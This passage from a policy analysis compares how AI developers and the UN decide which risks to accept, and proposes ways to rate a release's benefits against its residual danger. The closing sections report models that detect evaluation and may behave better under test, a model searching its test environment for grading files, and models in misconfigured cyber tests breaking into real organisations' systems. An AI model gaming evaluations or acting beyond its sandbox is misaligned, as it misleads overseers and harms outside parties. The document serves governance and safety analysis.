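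The limit itself is hard to check from outside. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition gives no frequency, unlike the British test for large industrial accidents, which also uses 50 deaths. The company estimates the severity and probability of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but without a stated limit, an outsider cannot tell whether an estimate of one such disaster in 100 years would be acceptable.

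OpenAI also uses "residual risk" differently from the UN. OpenAI judges it in light of the safeguards it has already implemented, so it is closer to what the UN calls present risk. Anthropic likewise assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, and requires each report to list the safeguards in place on a given date.

For some dangers, OpenAI and Anthropic measure a model's *uplift* against an old baseline. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's Tier 2 compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed baseline prevents a model's danger grade from falling merely because other companies have released equally dangerous models.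 But it does not show how much danger one more release would add today, which a company also needs to know to compare the danger with the benefit.

Google DeepMind's framework similarly uses critical capability levels, which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without added safeguards. In the previous version, from September 2025, most of these levels were part of the test for accepting risk. The misalignment levels were exploratory and had no such test. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in some areas. It also says that its risk assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but outsiders have little way to check how it makes them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

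### Where Anthropic weighs benefit

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the substantially new version that replaced this policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

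The new policy requires regular Risk Reports. For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence about its models, lists its safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. It then gives an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination", which states whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. This is the closest any of the four policies comes to the UN's comparison. Because the judgement about benefits is written down, employees and outsiders can challenge it.

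The policy does not explain how to reach that judgement. It has no scale for benefits, no rule about whose benefits count, and no statement of how much benefit could justify a given danger. In the earlier hospital example, a report could comply with the policy whether it concluded that the benefits justified the risk because break-ins fell overall, or rejected the release because it harmed the hospitals without security staff. It would also be hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic had applied the same standard to its previous model.

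Another weakness is timing, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require this analysis to include the benefits. The company can therefore release a model months before it has to explain publicly why the benefits justified the release. Anthropic may weigh them privately at the time, but when it explains the decision later, it is more likely to defend it than to change it.

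The policy is more specific about benefits in one case, when Anthropic relies on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger. Anthropic must then discuss the benefits of keeping its existing models available or of advancing the technology, including its own ability to contribute to safety research and public policy. These benefits may be real, but Anthropic could claim them for almost any advanced model, so they don't help it distinguish a model that hospitals urgently need from one that would mainly win customers. UN missions made a similar argument when they claimed top ratings by citing their mandates.

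The assessment might not cover the flaw-finder either. Anthropic's four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. None is specifically about breaking into computers. The company says it addresses other harms through its usage rules and other research, and it can add threats to a Risk Report because the listed ones are a minimum. But its policy would not require it to consider whether a flaw-finding model's benefits justified the danger to hospitals.

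Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument about other companies plays a major role. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

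Anthropic can also be more cautious than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had already paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Why the developers chose these designs

Anthropic abandoned fixed limits mainly because the total danger depends on every developer, so one company's pause might achieve little or even leave the least careful companies in the lead. It also found that detailed rules became outdated. Its 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance, but by 2024 the company had concluded that these could miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. Because they had to test every three months, teams spent time running tests that they could have spent improving them. Fixed lists of safeguards for future models also proved too rigid. Anthropic now prefers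 to describe the argument a developer must be able to make without prescribing the evidence for it.

Experience has exposed problems with testing that are good reasons not to specify every test years ahead, but they are not reasons to think a company can't state how important a release is. The UN also lets each country team choose its own evidence about its programmes, but still requires the team to give a rating at the end. Flexibility also has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

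Google DeepMind says it wants to address risks in proportion to their severity, and it has narrowed the definitions of its critical levels so that its strictest procedures apply to the most serious threats. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it promised a sharper focus on specific risks and clearer guidance on what counts as enough protection. Concentrating on a few severe dangers makes the work manageable, but a model can stay below every threshold and still cause a great deal of lesser harm with no benefit to offset it.

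OpenAI also releases models in stages because it learns things from real use that tests do not show. The failures during staff use of its long-running model support this. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Learning is therefore a benefit of release, but a small release can often provide much of it, so this benefit is a stronger reason to move slowly than to open a model to everyone.

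The nature of the product may also explain why none of the companies rates importance. A UN convoy has one purpose, while a general-purpose model may have millions of users who want different things. The serious dangers fall into a few categories that specialists can test for, but the benefits are spread across medicine, schoolwork, programming and much else, so a single rating for a whole model is hard to defend. Rating a particular form of release, such as lending the flaw-finder to hospital technicians, would be easier.

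### What the law adds

European law does the most to make companies state what risk they accept. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society at large. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, a company defines tiers of risk in advance, leaves a margin for error, and decides whether each risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. The company has to reduce any unacceptable risk before proceeding, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta said it would not, but the Act still applies to its models in Europe. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these developers since August 2026.

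OpenAI's legal framework shows the effect of the Code. It includes a section on deciding whether to accept a risk and a promise to record why a risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might fail. Its list of dangers includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its work on this exploratory and has not yet published tiers for it. OpenAI chooses its own tiers for the other dangers, so the law requires it to have a limit but does not set that limit. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk based on the scale and probability of harm and on the safeguards, without an importance rating.

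California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking its own published rules, but not for accepting too much danger if those rules allowed it.

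New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that test would probably have had to consider the purpose of the release, since whether a risk is reasonable usually depends partly on the reason for taking it. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's, with duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

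The companies' own policies helped shape these laws, as GovAI notes, so it is not surprising that the laws also focus on danger. OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety rules in the United States based on what models can do, and backs state laws until Congress acts. Such rules would require more developers to grade danger, but each would still judge privately what a release is worth.

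## Rating what a release is worth

Developers already write down some of the good they expect from a model. Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta outlines each frontier model's intended uses, anticipated benefits and planned form of release. It uses the outline to find comparable models and anticipate risks, but a list of expected benefits doesn't show which of two releases matters more.

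Some published proposals assess benefits as well as risks. *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance's Responsible AI Lab (RAIL), scores an AI system's expected benefits against its residual risks. It is meant for organisations that rely on AI systems, not developers releasing frontier models. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose that developers assess risks and benefits for each kind of access and each group of users. Their minimum requirements cover the model's abilities and each group's risk profile, but include no procedure for measuring benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists consistent criteria for accepting risk as an open problem.

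An importance rating for AI releases is therefore new. Its unit of decision comes mainly from Kembery and Reed and its scoring from the UN, and both need changes to suit AI.

### What to rate

A company should rate one capability, for one group of users, in one form of release, for a fixed period. For the hypothetical flaw-finder, that might be "finding flaws in hospital software, for vetted technicians, through a monitored service, from January to June". If the company rated the whole model, its best use would justify all the others. For much the same reason, the UN does not let a mission claim the top rating for its whole mandate.

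Even "cybersecurity" is too broad to be one capability. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair the same flaws in five software environments whose flaws were not public. The agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. In a second test, on 209 publicly known flaws, one system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded at all 20 attacks on one type of memory error but at only 11 of the repairs. The agents worked alone, so these scores don't show how much the model would help a human technician, but they are still a good reason to rate finding flaws and repairing them separately.

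The period should be about six months, half the UN's maximum, because other tools catch up quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models matched the cyber abilities of US models released four to seven months earlier. Downloadable weights are harder to rate this way, since the company can't take them back when the rating expires. The company should rate them over several years and expect much of the added benefit, and some of the added danger, to fade as other models improve.

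### Which benefits to count

The company should choose three to six public benefits and describe each as a change in people's lives. A developer of general-purpose models might use these:

- Fewer people lose essential services to cyberattacks.
- Fewer people lose money or private data to break-ins.
- Patients get effective treatment sooner.
- Outbreaks of disease kill fewer people.
- Developers and regulators find dangerous faults in AI systems sooner.

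It should publish the list before anyone proposes a release and use the same list every time. This keeps ratings comparable and prevents anyone from changing them by rewording the list, which UN teams can do.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) groups the benefits of downloadable models into outside scrutiny, AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader spread of benefits and power. This is a useful checklist, but wider adoption is only a means, so the company should ask what the extra users would do with the model, such as repairing the systems of small hospitals. Many people, however, value the spread of power for its own sake. A company that agrees should list it as a benefit, even though it is hard to score, because leaving it out would bias the method against open release.

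### Counting only what the release adds

Only the difference that the release makes should count:

added benefit = result with the release − result without it

Suppose technicians would fix 300 dangerous flaws in six months with the flaw-finder and 180 with the tools they already have. The added benefit is 120 repairs, so a company that claimed all 300 would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.5.

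The company must measure the danger the release adds against the same baseline it uses for the benefit. If it measured benefit against the tools of 2021 and danger against today's tools, almost any release would look good.

The company should also count each effect only once. In the earlier hospital example, public release prevented 18 break-ins a year at hospitals with security staff and caused 12 more at the others. The 18 belong in the importance rating and the 12 in the danger assessment. If the company put the net figure of six in the importance rating, it would count the 12 additional break-ins twice.

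### What defenders gained from Project Glasswing

The best evidence on the benefits of a dual-use capability comes from Project Glasswing, a release much like the loan of the flaw-finder. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws.

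Mosk compared 13 large firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, from six months before the launch to six months after. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access increased their public disclosures of flaws by about 120 per cent, or about 36 per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The increase was greatest for high-impact flaws, and Mosk found no sign that software makers took longer to fix reported flaws.

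Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China and found a smaller and less certain increase of about 40 per cent. This is probably the better guide for a company thinking of lending a model to American hospitals, because they can already use the best public American models. The estimate may be too low, though, since it covers only the first two months of access.

Neither comparison shows that attacks became rarer. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change detectably, although the counts were too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The study therefore supports claims about flaws found and fixed, but any figure for prevented attacks is still a forecast.

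Results for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, show how much the choice of measure matters. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
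| Patched | 629 |

A company that counted candidates would claim 60 times as much benefit as one that counted patches. Anthropic calls patches the more reliable measure, though a slow one. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, or 6 per cent. The share had risen to 12 per cent in November.

People's capacity to fix flaws is the bottleneck. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The same update projects that Anthropic's scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, a forecast that could easily be mistaken for a result. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the flaws as serious, and maintainers had patched 75.

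Existing tools were also already improving security. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that the restricted model found a single vulnerability in it (Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). A community effort then found 18 more, all of medium or low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

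The evidence from medicine is less direct. Mosk cites a 2026 study by Barwick and colleagues, which found that drug companies' investment in AI staff increased the number and success of their new drug projects. The study covers companies that chose to hire AI specialists, so it can't show what one more model would add for scientists in a programme such as OpenAI's Rosalind. New drugs also take years to reach patients, so a six-month rating for a biology release would have to rely on earlier results, such as how many designs pass a laboratory test, and treat any benefit to patients as a forecast.

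### From evidence to a rating

The UN averages an output's contributions to all its goals and multiplies the result by the likelihood of carrying it out. An AI company should change both parts:

score = largest added contribution to any one benefit × likelihood that users achieve it

Rating by the largest contribution avoids the fault that caused food distribution to rank below a training course. It gives no credit for breadth, but that matters less when each rating covers a single capability for a single group.

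Likelihood has to be redefined because making a model available is easy, but the work that comes afterwards may not get done, as happened with the unpatched flaws. It should measure whether users have the time, money and skill to produce the benefit within the period. If the company has only a forecast, it should rate likelihood no higher than 2 out of 5, however confident it is in the forecast.

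Contribution also needs fixed meanings. For cyberattacks on essential services, the scale might be:

| Contribution | Share of expected attacks that the release would prevent |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Under 2% |
| 2 | 2% to under 5% |
| 3 | 5% to under 15% |
| 4 | 15% to under 40% |
| 5 | 40% or more |

A score of 15 or more would put a release at level 2, a score of 8 to 14 at level 3, and anything lower at level 4. Level 1, the most important, would need a separate test. These cut-offs are invented, and a company should try them on past releases before relying on them.

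Suppose the country's hospitals expect 25 break-ins in six months and the loan to technicians would prevent 8 of them, or 32 per cent. The contribution is 4. If the only evidence is a forecast, the likelihood is 2, so the score is 8 and the release is at level 3. If a small trial shows that technicians find and repair the flaws, the likelihood might rise to 4, which would raise the score to 16 and put the release at level 2.

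The company could also raise the likelihood, and so the score, by paying people to help with repairs. This should be encouraged, but the company would have to test the repairs before counting them. Heldt and colleagues found that in 92 of 524 tests of defenders' work, some of it unfinished, a second attack succeeded after the defender had stopped the first.

### Revenue and market position

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination defines criticality as impact on the population, "not necessarily on the organisation". An AI company has an even stronger reason to keep its own gains out of the rating. If revenue counted, a popular novelty app could outrank the loan to hospitals. Kembery and Reed warn that a form of access might attract more paying customers and also make malicious users more capable.

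Developers can reasonably reply that safety research costs money and often requires access to the most capable models, so a company that falls behind may lose both its income and its influence over less careful rivals. Anthropic's policy allows a version of this argument. Some of this spending does happen. According to Mosk, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

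But income from any product could pay for that work, so the argument doesn't help a company decide which product to release. The same income also pays for more capable models, which bring new dangers.

A reasonable compromise is to count the safety work but not the revenue. If the company expects $50 million from a release and commits $2 million of it to testing medical-device software, it can score the testing, provided the testing would not happen otherwise. Revenue can also affect likelihood, as funding does in the UN's method, because a service that can't pay for its computers and monitoring may not last six months. The company should write its expected income next to the rating so that reviewers can see how much incentive it had to inflate the rating.

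Claims about competition and national strength need similar treatment. Meta's *Our Open Source Approach* (2025) argues that open release increases competition and supports American leadership in technology, economic growth and national security. Cheaper tools for the public would count as a benefit, but a larger market share for Meta would not. National leadership is harder to classify, because one country's gain may be another's loss. Mosk notes that Project Glasswing widened the gap in software security between firms in different countries.

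### Who should score

A developer can greatly overrate its own results. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares how Claude and the software's maintainers graded the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Maintainers may prefer lower grades because serious flaws mean urgent work, and Garrity's employer sells its own data on vulnerabilities. But the security firms that Anthropic hired also graded many flaws lower than Claude did.

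Outsiders also need enough detail to check the claims. In June, the security specialist Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has since published more, but Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202.

The scores should come from a panel whose members want different things. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers, experts and affected communities all help define and carry out assessments. For the flaw-finder, a panel of seven could have two hospital technicians, two software maintainers, a patient representative, a specialist in measuring effects and a company employee. The technicians would want access to the model, but the maintainers would know how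 many repairs they could handle, and patients would suffer if the model helped criminals.

The UN agencies in Somalia had a reason to check each other's claims because they competed for convoy seats, but employees of an AI company may all gain from every release. The company could create similar competition by having the panel score several proposed releases together and giving scarce computing power and monitoring staff to the highest-rated ones. The team behind the hospital loan would then have a reason to challenge exaggerated claims for the novelty app.

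Panel members should first score a few past releases together to agree on what a 3 means. They should then score each new release alone and write down their reasons before discussing it. They should not see the danger assessment. The company should keep the original scores with the final ones, so that a later reader can tell whether somebody talked the panel into a higher score.

### A test for the top rating

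The UN gives its top rating to work that saves lives at scale or has the Secretary-General's endorsement. For an AI release, the equivalent test should require both lifesaving value and an outside request:

1. The release will probably prevent at least 100 deaths within six months, and neither existing tools nor a narrower release would prevent them.
2. A public body responsible for the people in danger has asked for the release in writing and published its reasons.

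The number 100 is arbitrary, but a panel can apply it more consistently than the UN's "at scale", which has no number attached. A release might pass if a new virus were spreading and a health ministry asked the company to lend a model to five named laboratories developing a treatment.

A company could abuse the first condition by describing a long chain of events that might save lives. Because hospitals depend on software, for example, it could call any system that finds software flaws lifesaving. The panel should demand evidence for every step from repairing a flaw to saving a patient. A company could also multiply a tiny chance by an enormous number. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, it saves 1,000 lives on average. But it will almost certainly save nobody, so it fails a test that requires it to "probably" save lives. This rule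 counts against preparations for rare disasters, although they could still reach level 2.

The second condition depends on the public body's motives. A government might want the model for its own cyberattacks or to help a national industry, so the body making the request should not be an investor in the company or a user of the model. The top rating must also cover only the users and form of release in the request. Otherwise, a company could get the rating for a release to five laboratories and then cite it when launching the model to the public.

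In an emergency there may be no time to collect evidence. The panel could then grant the top rating for 30 days based only on the public body's request. It should do so only once for each release, because otherwise a company could keep renewing the emergency rating.

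## Estimating the danger that remains after safeguards

An importance rating shows how much danger a release could justify, but the company still has to estimate how much danger the release poses. In that estimate, it should count only the safeguards that will be working on the day of release.

### Building the estimate

The earlier hospital example included 400 hospitals without security staff, where public release of the flaw-finder raised the number of break-ins from 20 a year to 32. Suppose that 2,000 criminals could use the public version and that 30 per cent of them attack one of these hospitals each year, making 600 attempts. Without the model, one attempt in 30 succeeds, which gives the original 20 break-ins. The model's full help adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, but the safeguards keep that help from four-fifths of the attackers, who fall back on their old tools:

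480 blocked attempts × 3.3% = 16 break-ins

120 missed attempts × 13.3% = 16 break-ins

The total is 32, or 12 more than before. Multiplying four terms gives the same 12 directly:

extra severe incidents a year = malicious users with access × share who attempt a severe attack × added chance of success × share of attempts that safeguards miss

2,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 12

The company has to define a severe incident in advance. Here it is a break-in that locks a hospital's records.

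| Term | Meaning | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users with access | People who would use the model to do harm and can get it in the proposed form of release | Banned accounts, crime figures | A company sees only the users it catches |
| Share who attempt a severe attack | The fraction of them who try within a year | Past attacks, expert forecasts | The worst attacks have very few precedents |
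| Added chance of success | The chance with the model minus the chance without it | Controlled trials, tests of the model's abilities | Most trials cover novices and older models |
| Share of attempts that safeguards miss | The fraction of attackers who get the model's help anyway | Testers' efforts to defeat the safeguards | Testers may not think of what attackers will try |

The last term refers to whole attempts, not single requests. If a filter stops 90 per cent of harmful requests and an attacker tries ten phrasings of a request, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, assuming the tries are independent. A company that entered the single-request figure of 10 per cent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than six.

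The formula also assumes that the release doesn't tempt anyone new to attack. A newcomer's attack would not have happened without the model, so the company should count the attack's full chance of success, not just the increase due to the model. In the example, 60 newcomers whom the safeguards miss would cause another eight break-ins.

This formula is new, but two published models multiply similar terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly losses from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. It has no term for safeguards because it assumes attackers can use the AI without restriction. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus without being stopped, what share of them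 would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

### How many people would try

The share of people who would attempt a severe attack is the least known term, at least for the worst attacks. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million people with a laboratory PhD and the ability to make such a virus would try in a given year, with lower rates for capable people with less training. Together, these estimates imply roughly one attempt a century without AI. No historical record is long enough to distinguish that rate reliably from one several times higher or lower.

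Cybercrime is much more common, but attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate every term for one kind of ransomware attack. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that each step would succeed. The researchers also had a language model simulate five experts. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated ones.

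Errors in the terms accumulate. Suppose a company thinks each of its four estimates could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product could be about nine times too high or too low, a range spanning a factor of 81. Righetti's results have a similar spread. He estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic without advanced AI help at 0.15 per cent, with a range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median of 0.1 per cent and a range from 0.01 to 1 per cent.

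### Trials of uplift

The added chance of success is easier to study, because researchers can give a model to some people and withhold it from others. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One had ordinary internet access, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory without guidance on five tasks, three of which made up the core work of producing a virus.

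Only 4 of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that this comparison is weak evidence about whether the models help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

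A later analysis of all five tasks together suggested that the models helped modestly, multiplying the chance of completing the core tasks by an estimated 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. From a starting rate of 6.6 per cent, that range runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 9. Righetti's danger line is a gain of 10 points in the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. If AI also helped with planning the attack, a gain of that size would raise the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The trial used different people and simpler tasks, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025, now well over a year old, were probably below that line.

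Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing programming tasks, and participants knew which group they were in. The models often scored better alone than when a novice used them, so more skilful users might gain more.

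A company would overstate the danger if it assumed that a fourfold gain in accuracy on a computer test meant four times as many completed attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. But automation could narrow this gap. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent beat the median expert. In three laboratory experiments, robots running one model's code assembled DNA.

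Amazon's trial is the best example of deciding in advance what result would matter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

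Only the radiological plans met that rule. The company trained the model against the problem and updated its content filter, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the limit. Experts had rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four areas, so good instruction alone did not amount to material uplift. The trial's main limitation is unavoidable, since nobody could carry out the plans to see whether they worked. Its rule could also miss a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little for existing ones.

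Companies can't run a large trial before every release. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it does not suit models whose weights can be downloaded. METR also warns that the trial did not test whether AI helps teams of experts, which will be harder to study.

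Even a clear result about novices would not directly give the number of attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. Novices are presumably only part of the danger, so a company should apply the formula separately to novices, trained individuals and organised groups, and then add the results.

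### Hacking ability and safeguards

For hacking, more of the public evidence comes from tests of models working alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is strong evidence that it could do much of an attacker's technical work. But a perfect score can't show how much more dangerous the next model is, and neither result shows how much a particular criminal would gain.

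Murray and colleagues tried to make that connection for nine kinds of cyberattack. Using their models, they estimated that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of them, with the biggest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, so some of that drop may not reflect a real reduction in danger. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

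Some safeguard tests have had discouraging results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the safeguards. This figure reflects participants' impressions rather than a measured rate, and it doesn't show how many real attackers would succeed when a company monitors their accounts over several weeks.

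*BioTIER* (2026) describes a more exact test, with 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The AI company Reflection ran it on 13 models with downloadable weights for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's own model, Beam, answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless requests and refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk ones, so its safeguards missed about 35 per cent of the high-risk requests even though the testers did not rephrase them. Ten of the other models refused no more than 35.9 per cent. Someone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less, so a company should assume that the safeguards on such a release will miss close to 100 per cent of high-risk requests unless it has evidence that retraining fails.

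Several protections together might do much better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. Their median estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if frontier models also had closed weights and strong safeguards and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the protections would remove 89 per cent of the increase. But a company can't credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards, because part of it depends on other companies and on laws that may not exist.

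### Comparing a model with what people already have

Reflection judged Beam by the danger it added to what was already available. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, by which it meant that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar models whose weights can be downloaded. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since withholding Beam would do little good if a terrorist could already download an equally helpful model.

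The *Beam Model Technical Report* also shows that the danger a model adds can look small or large depending on what it is compared with. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first of 13 models with 61 per cent, only 0.3 points ahead of the next. But even the weakest model scored 48.3 per cent, while the median expert scored below 31 per cent.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people to see whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, another downloadable model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The results were not statistically significant, but with so few people, the trial could easily have missed an important difference. Reflection treated it as one piece of evidence among several, which is about as much weight as it should get.

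The larger flaw is that many small additions can make a large total. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 10 per cent to the existing danger, and 12 developers in turn use the full allowance. Every release follows the rule, but the danger grows to about 3.1 times its original level (1.1¹²). If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each could claim to have added nothing because the other model was available.

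A company should therefore make two estimates. To compare danger with benefit, it should estimate how much danger this release adds beyond that of today's tools. To check the risk ceiling, it should estimate the total danger from all its models, measured against a fixed earlier year. This two-estimate method is new.

A company's ceiling on its own risk would not limit the whole industry's total. If ten companies each stayed just below a ceiling of one disaster in ten years, together they could cause almost one a year. Only a regulator or a binding agreement could divide one limit among them. Until then, a company could set its own ceiling lower, on the assumption that several others will use the same rule.

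### When tests mislead

A company may enter the wrong numbers in the formula because a model behaves differently when tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model detects when it is being evaluated. If such a model behaves better during tests, the results will make it look safer than it is. Reflection saw a related problem when Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, but a model that did could get a score that is a poor measure of its ability.

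The cybersecurity tests at Anthropic went wrong in the opposite direction. In four incidents, testers told models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic first described three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that stage Anthropic thought the three were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

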